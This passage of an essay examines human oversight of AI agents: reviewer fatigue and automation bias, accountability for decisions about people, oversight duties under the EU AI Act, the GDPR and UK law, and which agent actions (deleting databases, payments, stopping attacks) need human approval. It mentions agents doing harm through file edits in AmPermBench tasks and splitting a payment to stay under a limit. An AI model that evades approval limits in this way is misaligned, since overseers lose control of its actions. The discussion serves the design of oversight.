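One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent acts, so the user has to foresee the consequences. Another objection is that better-aligned AI, which more reliably does what people want, will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has demonstrated this yet and that safety rules require oversight now. They accept that better displays would help, but a tired reviewer may not read the explanation on the display, and the explanation may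 be wrong.

Their evidence that using AI agents erodes people's skills is still thin. It includes developers' accounts of their own work and a brain-activity study of people writing essays with AI. Neither measured whether reviewers catch fewer dangerous commands after months on the job. Reflexively approving routine prompts probably doesn't preserve much skill, so a company could automate those approvals with little loss. But it would have to give reviewers paid time to practice in some other way.

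### Decisions that someone must answer for

The engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." When the action is deleting a branch, that responsibility is mostly a reason to use whichever reviewer makes fewer mistakes. The argument for having a human decide is stronger when the decision is about a person.

Suppose an automatic reviewer wrongly denies 1 in 100 valid medical claims and a doctor wrongly denies 3. Patients have a reason to prefer the machine, but a doctor can listen to new facts, explain the refusal, and be disciplined for negligence. The company may also have promised a human decision, as Cigna's health plans did.

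The two extra wrongful denials harm patients, who get little in return if the doctor signs each denial in 1.2 seconds. Someone can then be blamed for the decision, but nobody has considered the case. Time pressure is therefore a bigger problem for this position than for the others, because its benefits depend on the person using their judgement.

A manager can be responsible without approving every action, by answering for choosing the automatic reviewer, setting its limits and checking its mistakes. A separate human decision seems most justified when the outcome depends on one person's circumstances and that person may want to challenge it.

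### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that under Article 14, the maker must design such a system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Article 14 also requires the maker to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness doesn't give a hurried reviewer more time to check the system's output.

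Many agents fall outside these duties. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or if its maker intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. A general coding agent usually meets neither condition. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear requirement that they must carry out the maker's oversight measures. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system type.

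Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under European regulators' guidelines, a decision still counts as solely automated if human involvement is only token. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome and should consider all the relevant data.

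In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more automated decisions, with safeguards. It defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office, the regulator, has warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output.

None of these rules sets a minimum review time or a maximum number of decisions per reviewer. The UK warning comes closest to requiring proof of attention, but it doesn't prescribe a test such as a minimum catch rate. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, the AI Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. For other decisions, a regulator could still argue that someone with a few seconds per case can't have considered all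 the relevant data.

### Four actions

The table applies the positions to four actions. Some entries are inferences, because the sources don't discuss every case.

| Action | Automatic review | Design for reviewers | Personal responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a draft | Allow without a prompt | Show related changes together | A person decides whether to send it |
| Deleting a production database | Block unless the user named it, and have a person check | Ask which database the person means before showing the command | The database's owner decides |
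| Sending a payment | Allow within set limits | Use an approver who doesn't benefit from the payment | The budget holder approves it or sets the limits |
| Stopping a live attack | Contain it at once within set limits | Train people before an emergency | A named person authorises the response in advance |

If the program keeps earlier versions of a draft, an agent should need approval to send or publish it but not to edit it. However, the AmPermBench clean-up tasks show that editing a file can be harmful. If the file determines what another program deletes or whom it pays, changing it needs the same scrutiny as the deletion or payment.

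An agent should wait for a person's approval before deleting a production database, with an automatic reviewer as an extra barrier. The automatic reviewer is better at catching an obviously dangerous command, while the database's owner is more likely to know whether anyone still needs the data. Deletion is rarely urgent, so the agent could first cut off access for a week, which someone can reverse in minutes. If nothing has broken by then, the owner could approve the deletion.

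Only some payments need to wait for a person. An agent could pay a known supplier automatically if a person has already approved the invoice and the day's total stays under a limit. Without a limit on the total, the agent could split a $10,000 payment into twenty payments of $500. A payment to a new recipient or to changed bank details should wait until someone confirms the details through a separate channel, such as a call to a phone number already on file. Most invoices allow days for this, so a demand for payment within minutes is a warning sign.

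A live attack is the hardest case, because it does damage while the agent waits. Suppose an alarm has a probability q of being real, the attack costs r dollars a second, and a person takes t seconds to respond. If that person would catch a share b of false alarms and never dismiss a real attack, waiting is better only when

(1 − q) × b × S > q × r × t

where S is the cost of disconnecting a server needlessly. With q = 0.9, b = 0.8, r = $10 and a response time of three minutes, waiting is worthwhile only if a needless disconnection costs more than about $20,000. If it takes an hour for someone to answer at night, the figure rises to $405,000.

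For most servers, the agent should therefore disconnect first and call a person immediately afterwards. The advance authorisation should cover only a few servers at a time, or an attacker could set off false alarms to make the company shut down its own network. It should also exclude systems with no safe way to stop, such as a server that monitors hospital patients. Wiping the disks should wait for a person, because nobody can undo it and it may destroy the evidence of how the attacker got in.
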